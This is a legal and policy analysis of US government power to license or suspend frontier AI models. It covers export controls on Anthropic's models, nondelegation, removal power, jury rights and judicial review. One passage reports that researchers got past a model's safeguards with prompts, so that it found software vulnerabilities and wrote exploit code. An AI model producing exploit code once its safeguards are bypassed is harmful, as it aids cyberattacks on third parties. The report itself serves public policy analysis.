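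In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the same act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Forcing a company to supply the military is at least closer to the act's original purpose than collecting safety reports, though Lawfare noted that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are a poor fit for a dispute over AI safeguards. Critics of vague delegations have a strong example in an act that a Democratic president used to learn about the dangers of AI models and a Republican defense secretary used to threaten a company over its safety limits.

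### Why the National Institute of Standards and Technology cannot license anyone

Executive Order 14110 also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop national standards for AI. Mark and Scher point out that NIST is not a regulator. Its founding statute authorizes it to set technical standards and work with companies that adopt them voluntarily, but not to enforce those standards or penalize anyone.

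NIST could publish a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, could run it. If a model failed, neither could order its developer to withhold it. The president could not give them that power by executive order, because an agency has only the powers Congress grants it.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, does issue licenses, but Congress gave it that power to control exports.

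### The voluntary framework of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

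Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The order's disclaimer of licensing is narrow, providing only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit. It does not stop officials from using other laws, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that relied on the disclaimer could not sue the government for violating it.

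### How Fable and Mythos went offline and came back

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive security work. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald.

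At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

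The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

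Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that CAISI researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

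On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for research.

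Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments work much like conditions on a license, but Anthropic agreed to them in private negotiations, and they do not apply to its competitors.

On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026).

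### The legal authority that Commerce claimed

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

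Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis to worry about foreign spies. But the letter also covered Canadians, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this regulation against every country.

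The other ground is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns new technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", which the version on FindLaw ties to technology the government has identified through a process with notice and comment. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for dangers that cannot wait. Kessler later told Congress that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it.

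Both grounds also depend on whether a person who uses a model receives an export. Suppose a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's California office copies Fable's weights. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the company needs a license if the weights are controlled. But when a programmer in Vancouver types a question into Fable and gets an answer, the weights never leave Anthropic's computers.

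Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the second case is probably not an export. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in support. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

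Commerce could reply that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That theory supports controlling dangerous answers much better than it supports banning every use of the model, including harmless uses such as help with a cover letter.

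Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text weakened the government's case because Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

### Why a court challenge would be difficult

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Legion, an Anthropic customer, filed on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic did not join the suit.

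*Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export-control functions from that section. Without the exemption, the decision would probably help such a plaintiff, because a judge would look for the best reading of "export" and the bureau's own earlier opinions would reduce the weight of its new one. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* provision for export controls, also covers notice and comment and the ordinary right to sue an agency. A company therefore cannot bring a standard claim that the department ignored evidence or failed to explain itself.

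A challenger can still argue that the directive violated the Constitution or that officials plainly exceeded their statutory authority. Courts usually require a very clear violation before they accept the statutory argument. Even so, judges might follow *Loper Bright*'s approach, since interpreting statutes was their job long before the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, or they might apply the major questions doctrine. The government would reply that the directive concerned national security.

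Commerce withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, leaving the court no order to suspend. The government can argue that the withdrawal ended the dispute. Legion's best answer is that the department reserved the right to issue such a directive again.

### The Cato and Center for American Progress criticisms

Writing for Cato in July, Londoño called the result a "licensing system in disguise". He expects companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests to face retaliation, and he thinks the industry could not have known that export controls were possible. By his account, another private company raised the complaint against Fable, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate a resolution in private.

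The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from August, reaches nearly the same conclusion. By then the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The center argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. For example, it says an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

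The center mainly fears a president who can use power over dangerous models secretly and alone. It does not object to the executive branch having that power. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. An earlier report from the center listed the Defense Production Act and emergency powers among the tools a White House can use on AI.

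Both organizations want Congress to act, but they want different laws. Londoño wants a narrow statute, mainly to reduce the government's discretion, and he points to the Great American AI Act as an alternative that Congress is already considering. The center would accept a good deal of discretion under supervision. Its law would expressly authorize the president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

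A president could veto a congressional override, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. It would be simpler to make every restriction expire after 30 days unless Congress passed a law extending it.

### Distrust of officials or a better statute

The critics who distrust officials have some evidence of a political motive. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A federal judge had found his department's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. But Kessler testified that the letter was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, and the administration also asked OpenAI to delay a release, which makes a grudge against one company less likely.

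The evidence of a bad process is much stronger and does not depend on anyone's motive. The letter to Anthropic came without a detailed explanation. The chosen law controls foreigners, but an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily, so the restriction matched the danger poorly and cut off people who posed no threat. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard evaluation and of proportionate remedies. Just Security suggested that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had only private, one-off orders available.

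Under a statute that required written reasons, equal tests for competing models and a chance to fix the problem first, officials would have responded to the Amazon report by running Amazon's prompts on Fable and its rivals. If weaker models did equally well, as Anthropic found, the officials would have had to explain why they were restricting only Fable. If Fable proved uniquely dangerous, they could have ordered a better safeguard for all users, wherever they came from. An official with a grudge could still have exaggerated the danger, but a judge could have checked the claim against the record.

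This partly supports the proponents' case for defined procedures. The Export Control Reform Act already contained procedures, but Commerce relied on a faster route in the same act. A new licensing statute would not stop the government from using older powers to avoid the new procedures unless Congress also restricted those powers. The center recognizes this problem, since it wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever law the administration uses. These limits would leave a president less room to improvise in a real emergency.

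Libertarians face a different problem, because defeating a licensing bill would not keep the government out of model releases. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for every AI lab whose model has a flaw. Until a court tests the export-control theory, a cautious company has to assume that Washington does. But this is not an argument for a licensing agency with vague powers, since the same officials might well have run it.

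### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

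The accord is not a statute or a regulation, so missing the deadline does not by itself break federal law, and a developer that never signed has no obligations under it. It also cannot give an agency the power to refuse a release, for the same reason that an executive order cannot.

The accord may still have some legal consequences, even though it contains no penalty that a court could enforce. A company that tells customers it has an independent auditor when it does not could face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, as with any other false claim about its products. The government could also respond to a broken promise with export controls, as Commerce has already reserved the right to do with Anthropic, and a company deciding whether to keep its commitments has to consider that possibility.

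## Constitutional limits that clear wording cannot remove

If a licensing statute named every power its agency needed, companies would lose most of their arguments about what Congress meant, but they could still argue that the Constitution forbids what Congress plainly did. They could challenge the breadth of the agency's discretion, any protection its leaders had from removal by the president, and any fines it imposed without a jury. Courts have almost never struck down a statute for giving away legislative power, but since 2024 the Supreme Court has ruled against agencies on both removal and fines.

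### The intelligible-principle test

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its legislative power, but by 1825 the Supreme Court had accepted that Congress may leave some discretion to officials.

The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). A tariff law let the president adjust import duties to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Court upheld it because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of a New Deal recovery law. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, with no guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries.

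According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), those are the only two times the Court has struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds. It has accepted some very loose standards since then. For example, Congress could let an agency license broadcasters in the "public interest" and tell the EPA to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health.

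The doctrine seemed about to revive in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The Court upheld a law that let the attorney general decide how a sex-offender registry applied to people convicted before the law passed. But Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but said he was willing to reconsider the test.

### The telephone fund case of 2025

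The later case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2 percent of the companies' projected revenue. An advocacy group, Consumers' Research, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax and should have set a maximum amount or rate.

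In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices, including Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, rejected the argument. Justice Kagan wrote that a statute must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The statute in this case let the FCC collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed the instruction if 500 pizzas arrive. Congress had also named the people the fund should help and required the subsidized services to be essential, widely used and affordable.

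Kagan thought a numerical limit was a poor test of whether Congress had controlled an agency. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass that test, even though it left the agency free to do almost anything, while a law that set strict limits in words but gave no number would fail.

Two parts of the opinion would help an AI agency's lawyers and one would hurt them. The telephone law describes its subject as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC updates as technology advances, and Kagan found no problem with this because the criteria for choosing services stay the same. Congress could likewise let an AI agency revise its tests as models change. The Court also approved the FCC's use of a private company to prepare its figures, since the FCC had the final say, and sponsors of bills that rely on private auditors will cite that part. But Kagan repeated an older rule that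 Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the entire national economy than when they settle a narrow technical point. Notice & Comment expects lower courts to develop this idea of proportionality, because all three main opinions emphasized it.

### A vague licensing law and a detailed one

A law might forbid anyone to release a frontier model without a permit and give the licensing office no guidance except to grant or refuse permits so as to "reduce major security risks". The government would point out that "security" is narrower than "public interest", a standard that courts accepted for broadcasting licenses.

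The word "reduce" is a weakness because it doesn't limit how far the office can go. An office that refused one permit in a hundred would reduce the risks, and so would an office that refused every permit. The telephone law set a point at which the FCC had to stop. The intelligible-principle test is supposed partly to ensure that judges can decide whether an agency has obeyed the law, and a judge would have trouble deciding that here. This law would also affect much of the economy, and it has no other provisions to make its key phrase more definite.

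The law would probably survive anyway. The Court has almost always found that a law gives enough guidance, and a judge could read "major" as covering only large-scale disasters and infer from "reduce" that the office may do no more than the danger requires. But a company would have a stronger case against this law than the one the telephone companies' supporters had to answer in 2025.

Another law might require permits only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would have to refuse a permit if its tests showed that a model would substantially help an untrained person make a weapon able to kill 1,000 people, or would let that person shut down a regional power grid. Otherwise it would have to grant the permit within 90 days. It could lower the compute threshold if it found that smaller models had reached the same abilities. This law would easily satisfy the test in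 *Consumers' Research* because Congress would have stated the policy, limited the office's reasons for refusing a permit, and specified when it must grant one.

### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

In his *Gundy* dissent, Gorsuch argued that the intelligible-principle test had become too weak and described three things the Constitution allows Congress to do. Congress may decide the policy itself and leave officials to fill in the details. It may make a rule depend on a fact that officials must find. It may also give the president or the courts duties that overlap with their existing constitutional powers, such as the president's powers in foreign affairs. For Gorsuch, the most important question is whether Congress or the agency made the policy judgment.

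The vague law would very likely fail because Congress would have left the office to decide how much danger the country should accept in return for a useful model. The government might argue that security is already the president's business, but Gorsuch thinks only Congress can make laws that regulate private conduct.

Most of the detailed law would pass Gorsuch's test, because the office would mainly be finding facts about what a model can do. The word "substantially" might be a problem, since raising a novice's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent could count as substantial help or trivial help. Congress could replace the word with a number, such as a rise of ten percentage points in a controlled trial. That would satisfy Gorsuch better, but if Congress chose the number badly, the office could not correct it. The power to lower the threshold should also pass, because it depends on a finding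 about smaller models. It would be more likely to fail if the office could lower the threshold whenever it thought this appropriate.

Gorsuch's test is not the law. Only Thomas and Alito joined his dissent in *Consumers' Research*, and Roberts, who had sided with him in *Gundy*, joined Kagan's opinion, so Gorsuch would need two more votes. The Harvard comment described "another bad year for nondelegation". Supporters of a stricter doctrine still have some reasons for hope. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* points out that the group Consumers' Research never asked the justices to overturn their precedents, and the Cato Institute article *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that none of those precedents prevents the Court from striking down another statute. A bill's sponsors should treat a stricter doctrine as a small risk with severe consequences,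 because the office could lose its whole permit power and only Congress could restore it.

### Why a broader grant can be both safer and riskier

The major questions doctrine gives a bill's sponsors good reason to grant the agency's powers in broad, express words, but those same words can strengthen a nondelegation challenge. The table compares three ways of writing the power of the Office of Frontier AI, the invented agency from earlier examples. The entries are predictions.

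| What the statute lets the Office do | Major questions doctrine | Intelligible-principle test | Gorsuch's nondelegation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make rules to reduce major security risks, with no mention of permits | Probably no power to require permits | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
| Require a permit for any AI activity, on any terms it considers necessary | Clear authorization | In real danger | Almost certainly invalid |
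| Require permits for training and release, and refuse them on listed grounds | Clear authorization | Valid | Mostly valid |

A judge can often save a vague statute by reading it narrowly. In the telephone case, Kagan rejected the challengers' claim that the FCC could collect as much as it liked. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that she cited *Loper Bright* while giving the agency much more limited powers. If Congress expressly gives an agency unlimited power, a judge cannot read the statute narrowly and would have to accept the power or strike it down.

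Drafters can avoid most of this problem because a statute can grant a broad power and still give specific guidance for using it. Congress can expressly authorize the Office to stop any company in the country from training a model, and also spell out the few circumstances in which the Office may do so.

Unforeseen dangers are harder to cover, because adding "or any other danger" to the list would stop it from limiting anything. A clause that covers only new dangers of comparable severity would be safer. The telephone law has a similar clause, which lets the FCC add new principles if they are consistent with the rest of the statute. The Court found that this did not let the agency rewrite its own authority. A clause limited to comparable dangers would therefore probably survive today, though Gorsuch might say that Congress had left the Office to decide which dangers are comparable.

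### Who can fire the agency's leaders

People who fear political interference might want an independent commission to license AI. Such commissions usually have several members from both parties who serve long terms, and the president can fire them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. That protection depended on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this because the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

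In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it. He said this power includes making binding rules, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing. He thought the Court's more recent cases had left little of *Humphrey's Executor*, but added, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it."

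Under this decision, an AI commission that made rules, decided permit applications and punished violations would be exercising executive power, and Congress could not stop the president from firing its members at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the main models for AI licensing, among the agencies that will probably lose their independence.

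If a bill protected the commissioners from removal anyway, the Court could strike out that protection and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it usually does when it finds a removal protection unconstitutional. The commission would then keep its permit powers under the president's control, a result the bill's sponsors did not want. Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, doubted that Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had expected this outcome, which lawmakers voting on an AI bill now can foresee.

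### What Congress can still do to insulate decisions

The Senate can still refuse to confirm a president's choices. Congress could also keep the outward form of an independent commission, with several members from both parties, but Sotomayor explained that this offers little protection because a president can fire all the members from the other party, or keep firing people until only a loyal chair remains. Career staff are somewhat safer, but Gorsuch noted that the government had recently removed civil service protection from tens of thousands of positions that influence policy, and that the White House already reviews the major rules of many independent agencies.

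The Court left some questions open. Roberts suggested that the Federal Reserve may be different because it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents never fully controlled. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court wrote that even the appearance of independence is key to the Federal Reserve's design. An AI commission could argue that markets and foreign governments need to trust its decisions too, but the argument would probably fail because the commission has no comparable history. Roberts also left open the position of judges on special tribunals such as the Tax Court, which might matter for the permit judges in the Center for AI Policy's model bill.

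A body with no executive power need not answer to the president. Roberts cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which can merely assist Congress. Congress might therefore be able to create an independent board that tests AI models and publishes the scores, while an official whom the president can fire decides on permits. A president who wanted to approve a friend's dangerous model would then have to do so despite the board's published scores.

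The board's position would weaken if its findings had automatic legal effects. If a failing score barred a company from releasing its model, the board would in practice be deciding who gets a permit, and a court could well call that executive power. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is, because the Court declined to define executive power any further than the FTC's case required.

### Accountability and favoritism after Slaughter

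*Slaughter* weakens the objection that voters cannot remove the officials who would decide on AI models. The president can now fire the head of any such agency for an unpopular decision, and Roberts argued that voters therefore know whom to blame. The ruling does not address Bakst's main point that Congress should make the important choices. A presidential election is also a crude way to judge a permit decision, since voters choose a president for many reasons and a second-term president cannot run again.

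The fear of political abuse becomes stronger. Sotomayor warned that presidents could use the formerly independent agencies to punish enemies and do favors for allies. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared much of this worry. Agencies still have the power to write rules and judge disputes, he wrote, and "now the house is white". He was especially concerned about the combined effect, since a company that survives an FCC investigation may then face a hostile FTC rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for breaking a new securities regulation. An AI developer awaiting a permit would have one more reason to please the president.

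The older system did not prevent favoritism, though. Gorsuch recalled that Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had been investigating. In 2025, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally in force, the FCC's chairman publicly threatened broadcasters over a late-night host's remarks. The Commerce Department, which shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, was never independent. *Slaughter* removed a real but imperfect protection that a future AI commission might have had.

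Supporters of licensing can no longer promise a neutral commission, so the permit standard has to provide more of the protection against abuse. A president can replace the head of the Office, but the new head still has to grant a permit to a company that meets the criteria in the statute, and the company can sue if the Office refuses.

The ruling may also affect nondelegation cases, but it is hard to say how. Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly now that the president controls so much delegated power. Kavanaugh may react differently. According to SCOTUSblog, his concurrence in the telephone case left open whether he would have voted the same way if an independent agency had been making the policy. *Slaughter* removes that concern for an AI commission. Gorsuch would need Kavanaugh's vote, or another justice's, to get a majority.

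### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", meaning the kinds of cases the old English courts of law heard with juries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court.

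Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, by Gilbert Orbea, divides the Court's reasoning into two steps. A judge first asks whether the case resembles a traditional lawsuit. The remedy matters most, and a fine meant to punish is a traditional legal remedy. The judge then asks whether the case concerns "public rights", which agencies may decide without a jury. The Court has never fully defined these rights, but they include immigration, foreign commerce, tax collection, public benefits and patents.

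How *Jarkesy* would apply to an AI agency's fines probably depends on the violation:

- A company gives the agency false test results. This is close to fraud, so the agency almost certainly could not collect a fine without offering a jury.
- A company protects its model weights carelessly, and criminals steal them and hurt people. This resembles an ordinary negligence suit, and the company would have a strong claim to a jury.
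- A company trains a large model without a permit. The common law had no such offense. The agency could cite *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let a federal agency impose fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, but Gorsuch clearly dislikes it.
- A company sends weights to a foreign buyer without permission. The agency could argue that this concerns foreign commerce and therefore public rights.

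Only the rule about fraud is reasonably settled, and the Court may soon change the rest. In 2026 it agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about an agency's power to judge violations of the rules for hiring temporary foreign farmworkers. The decision could narrow or confirm the public rights exception.

### How an AI agency could still use fines

Congress has a safer model in *FCC v. AT&T*, which the Court decided eight to one on June 4, 2026. The FCC had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay fines for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T. The companies argued that *Jarkesy* made the orders unconstitutional. Roberts disagreed, because a company that gets such an order does not have to pay the fine. To collect it, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and convince a jury, which owes no deference to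 the FCC's findings.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists the features that made the FCC's orders nonbinding. The FCC cannot collect the penalty itself, the unpaid amount accrues no interest, nonpayment brings no further penalty, and the FCC may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take money from a person's wages or tax refund.

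An AI agency could copy this system. It could investigate a company that trained a model without a permit, order it to pay $100 million, and send the case to the Justice Department if the company refused. The agency could impose large fines, including daily fines like those in Senator Hawley's bill, but the government should expect to prove its case in court before it can force anyone to pay. The Congressional Research Service notes that relying on the Justice Department to sue gives it more control over enforcement, since it may decline to do so. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits instead.

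One of the FCC's safeguards is especially important under licensing because an AI developer will usually need another permit before long. If the agency could refuse that permit until the company paid a fine, the fine would be binding in practice even though no jury had approved it. A careful statute would forbid this but still let the agency consider the same evidence of bad security when deciding whether a new model was safe.

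### Refusing or withdrawing a permit

The jury-trial rule in *Jarkesy*, which concerned civil fines, would probably not apply when an AI agency refuses a permit. A refusal orders no payment and is meant to prevent harm, and the old courts of law did not hold jury trials over whether the government should license a product. If so, the agency could refuse permits after its own hearing, subject to ordinary review by a judge. The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI permits, but a ruling that refusals need juries would disrupt licensing of all kinds.

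Withdrawing a permit is somewhat riskier for the agency. A permit holder has usually spent money in reliance on the permit, and due process generally entitles it to notice and a fair hearing, though not to a jury. The company might also argue that the agency was punishing it for past conduct. That argument would be weak if new tests had shown that the model was dangerous, and much stronger if the agency suspended a safe model for 30 days because its developer had filed a report late. It would be stronger still if the agency offered to restore the permit for $50 million.

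Some lower courts have already extended *Jarkesy* beyond fines. Orbea, whose organization represented supporters of the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T*, mentions a decision that canceled an FTC order telling a tax software company to stop deceptively advertising its product as "free". He thinks such decisions go too far and that the Supreme Court has signaled a limit. He may be right, but *FCC v. AT&T* concerned only orders to pay money, so it did not settle how far *Jarkesy* applies to orders to stop doing something.

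A developer can insist on a jury before it pays a $1 million fine for false statements, but it probably has no right to a jury when the agency keeps a model worth billions of dollars off the market. An agency that wants to punish a company quickly will therefore be tempted to withdraw its permit. Congress could reduce that temptation by limiting the grounds for withdrawal to a list of present dangers and leaving punishment for past violations to the courts.

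## Court review of technical judgments and the time that rules take

Even when a licensing statute is constitutional and plainly covers a model, the company can argue that officials judged the evidence badly. Courts still handle that argument through arbitrary-and-capricious review, which *Loper Bright* did not change. In that review, they mostly check that the agency had sensible reasons.

An agency's rules survive court review if it has gathered evidence, answered objections and explained its reasoning, all of which takes time. Some supporters of AI licensing fear that the rules would be obsolete before they took effect.

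### What State Farm asks of an agency

The leading case on court review of technical judgments is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The federal highway safety agency had required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts. It withdrew the requirement in 1981 because most carmakers planned to use detachable belts, which it doubted would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and its finding about the belts did not fit the evidence.

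The Court said that an agency's rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Lower courts have added to these duties. Pierce (2026) explains in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that an agency making a rule must also disclose the data it relies on and respond to well-supported criticism. An agency that changes its position has to admit the change and give reasons for it.

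Agencies rarely fail this test in the Supreme Court. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder 2026) cites a 2016 study that found 64 such challenges since *State Farm*, with the agency losing 13 percent of them. Bolinder, a law professor who once represented the *Loper Bright* fishermen, thinks courts should be strict about an agency's legal authority but very lenient about its choices within that authority, and should not overturn a choice merely because a judge thinks it unwise.

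Even under lenient review, an agency can lose for failing to answer a comment. The EPA imposed a single ozone plan on more than 20 states after calculating which pollution controls were worth their cost. Commenters asked whether the calculation would still hold if some states dropped out. The EPA noted the problem but didn't answer it, and in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court put the plan on hold. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the EPA had received thousands of comments and that the number of states probably made no difference to the calculation. An AI agency should expect similar disputes over which comments deserved an answer.

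### Law and technical judgment in Seven County

In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act required the Board to write a "detailed" statement of the project's effects, and the Board produced more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court canceled the approval anyway because the Board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling and refining that the railroad would encourage.

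All eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that courts decide afresh what "detailed" means, because that is a legal question. But they owe the agency "substantial deference" on how much detail a particular report needs, which he considered mostly a matter of fact and judgment.

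The Harvard Law Review's comment *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) argues that the line between these questions is unprincipled. The justices could have decided what a detailed statement must contain, and they explained in only a few sentences why they left so much of that decision to the Board. Since the two kinds of review now differ so much, a court can settle many cases by how it labels the question. Bolinder answers that the deference came from the statute, which required only a report. A statute with stricter terms would leave an agency less discretion.

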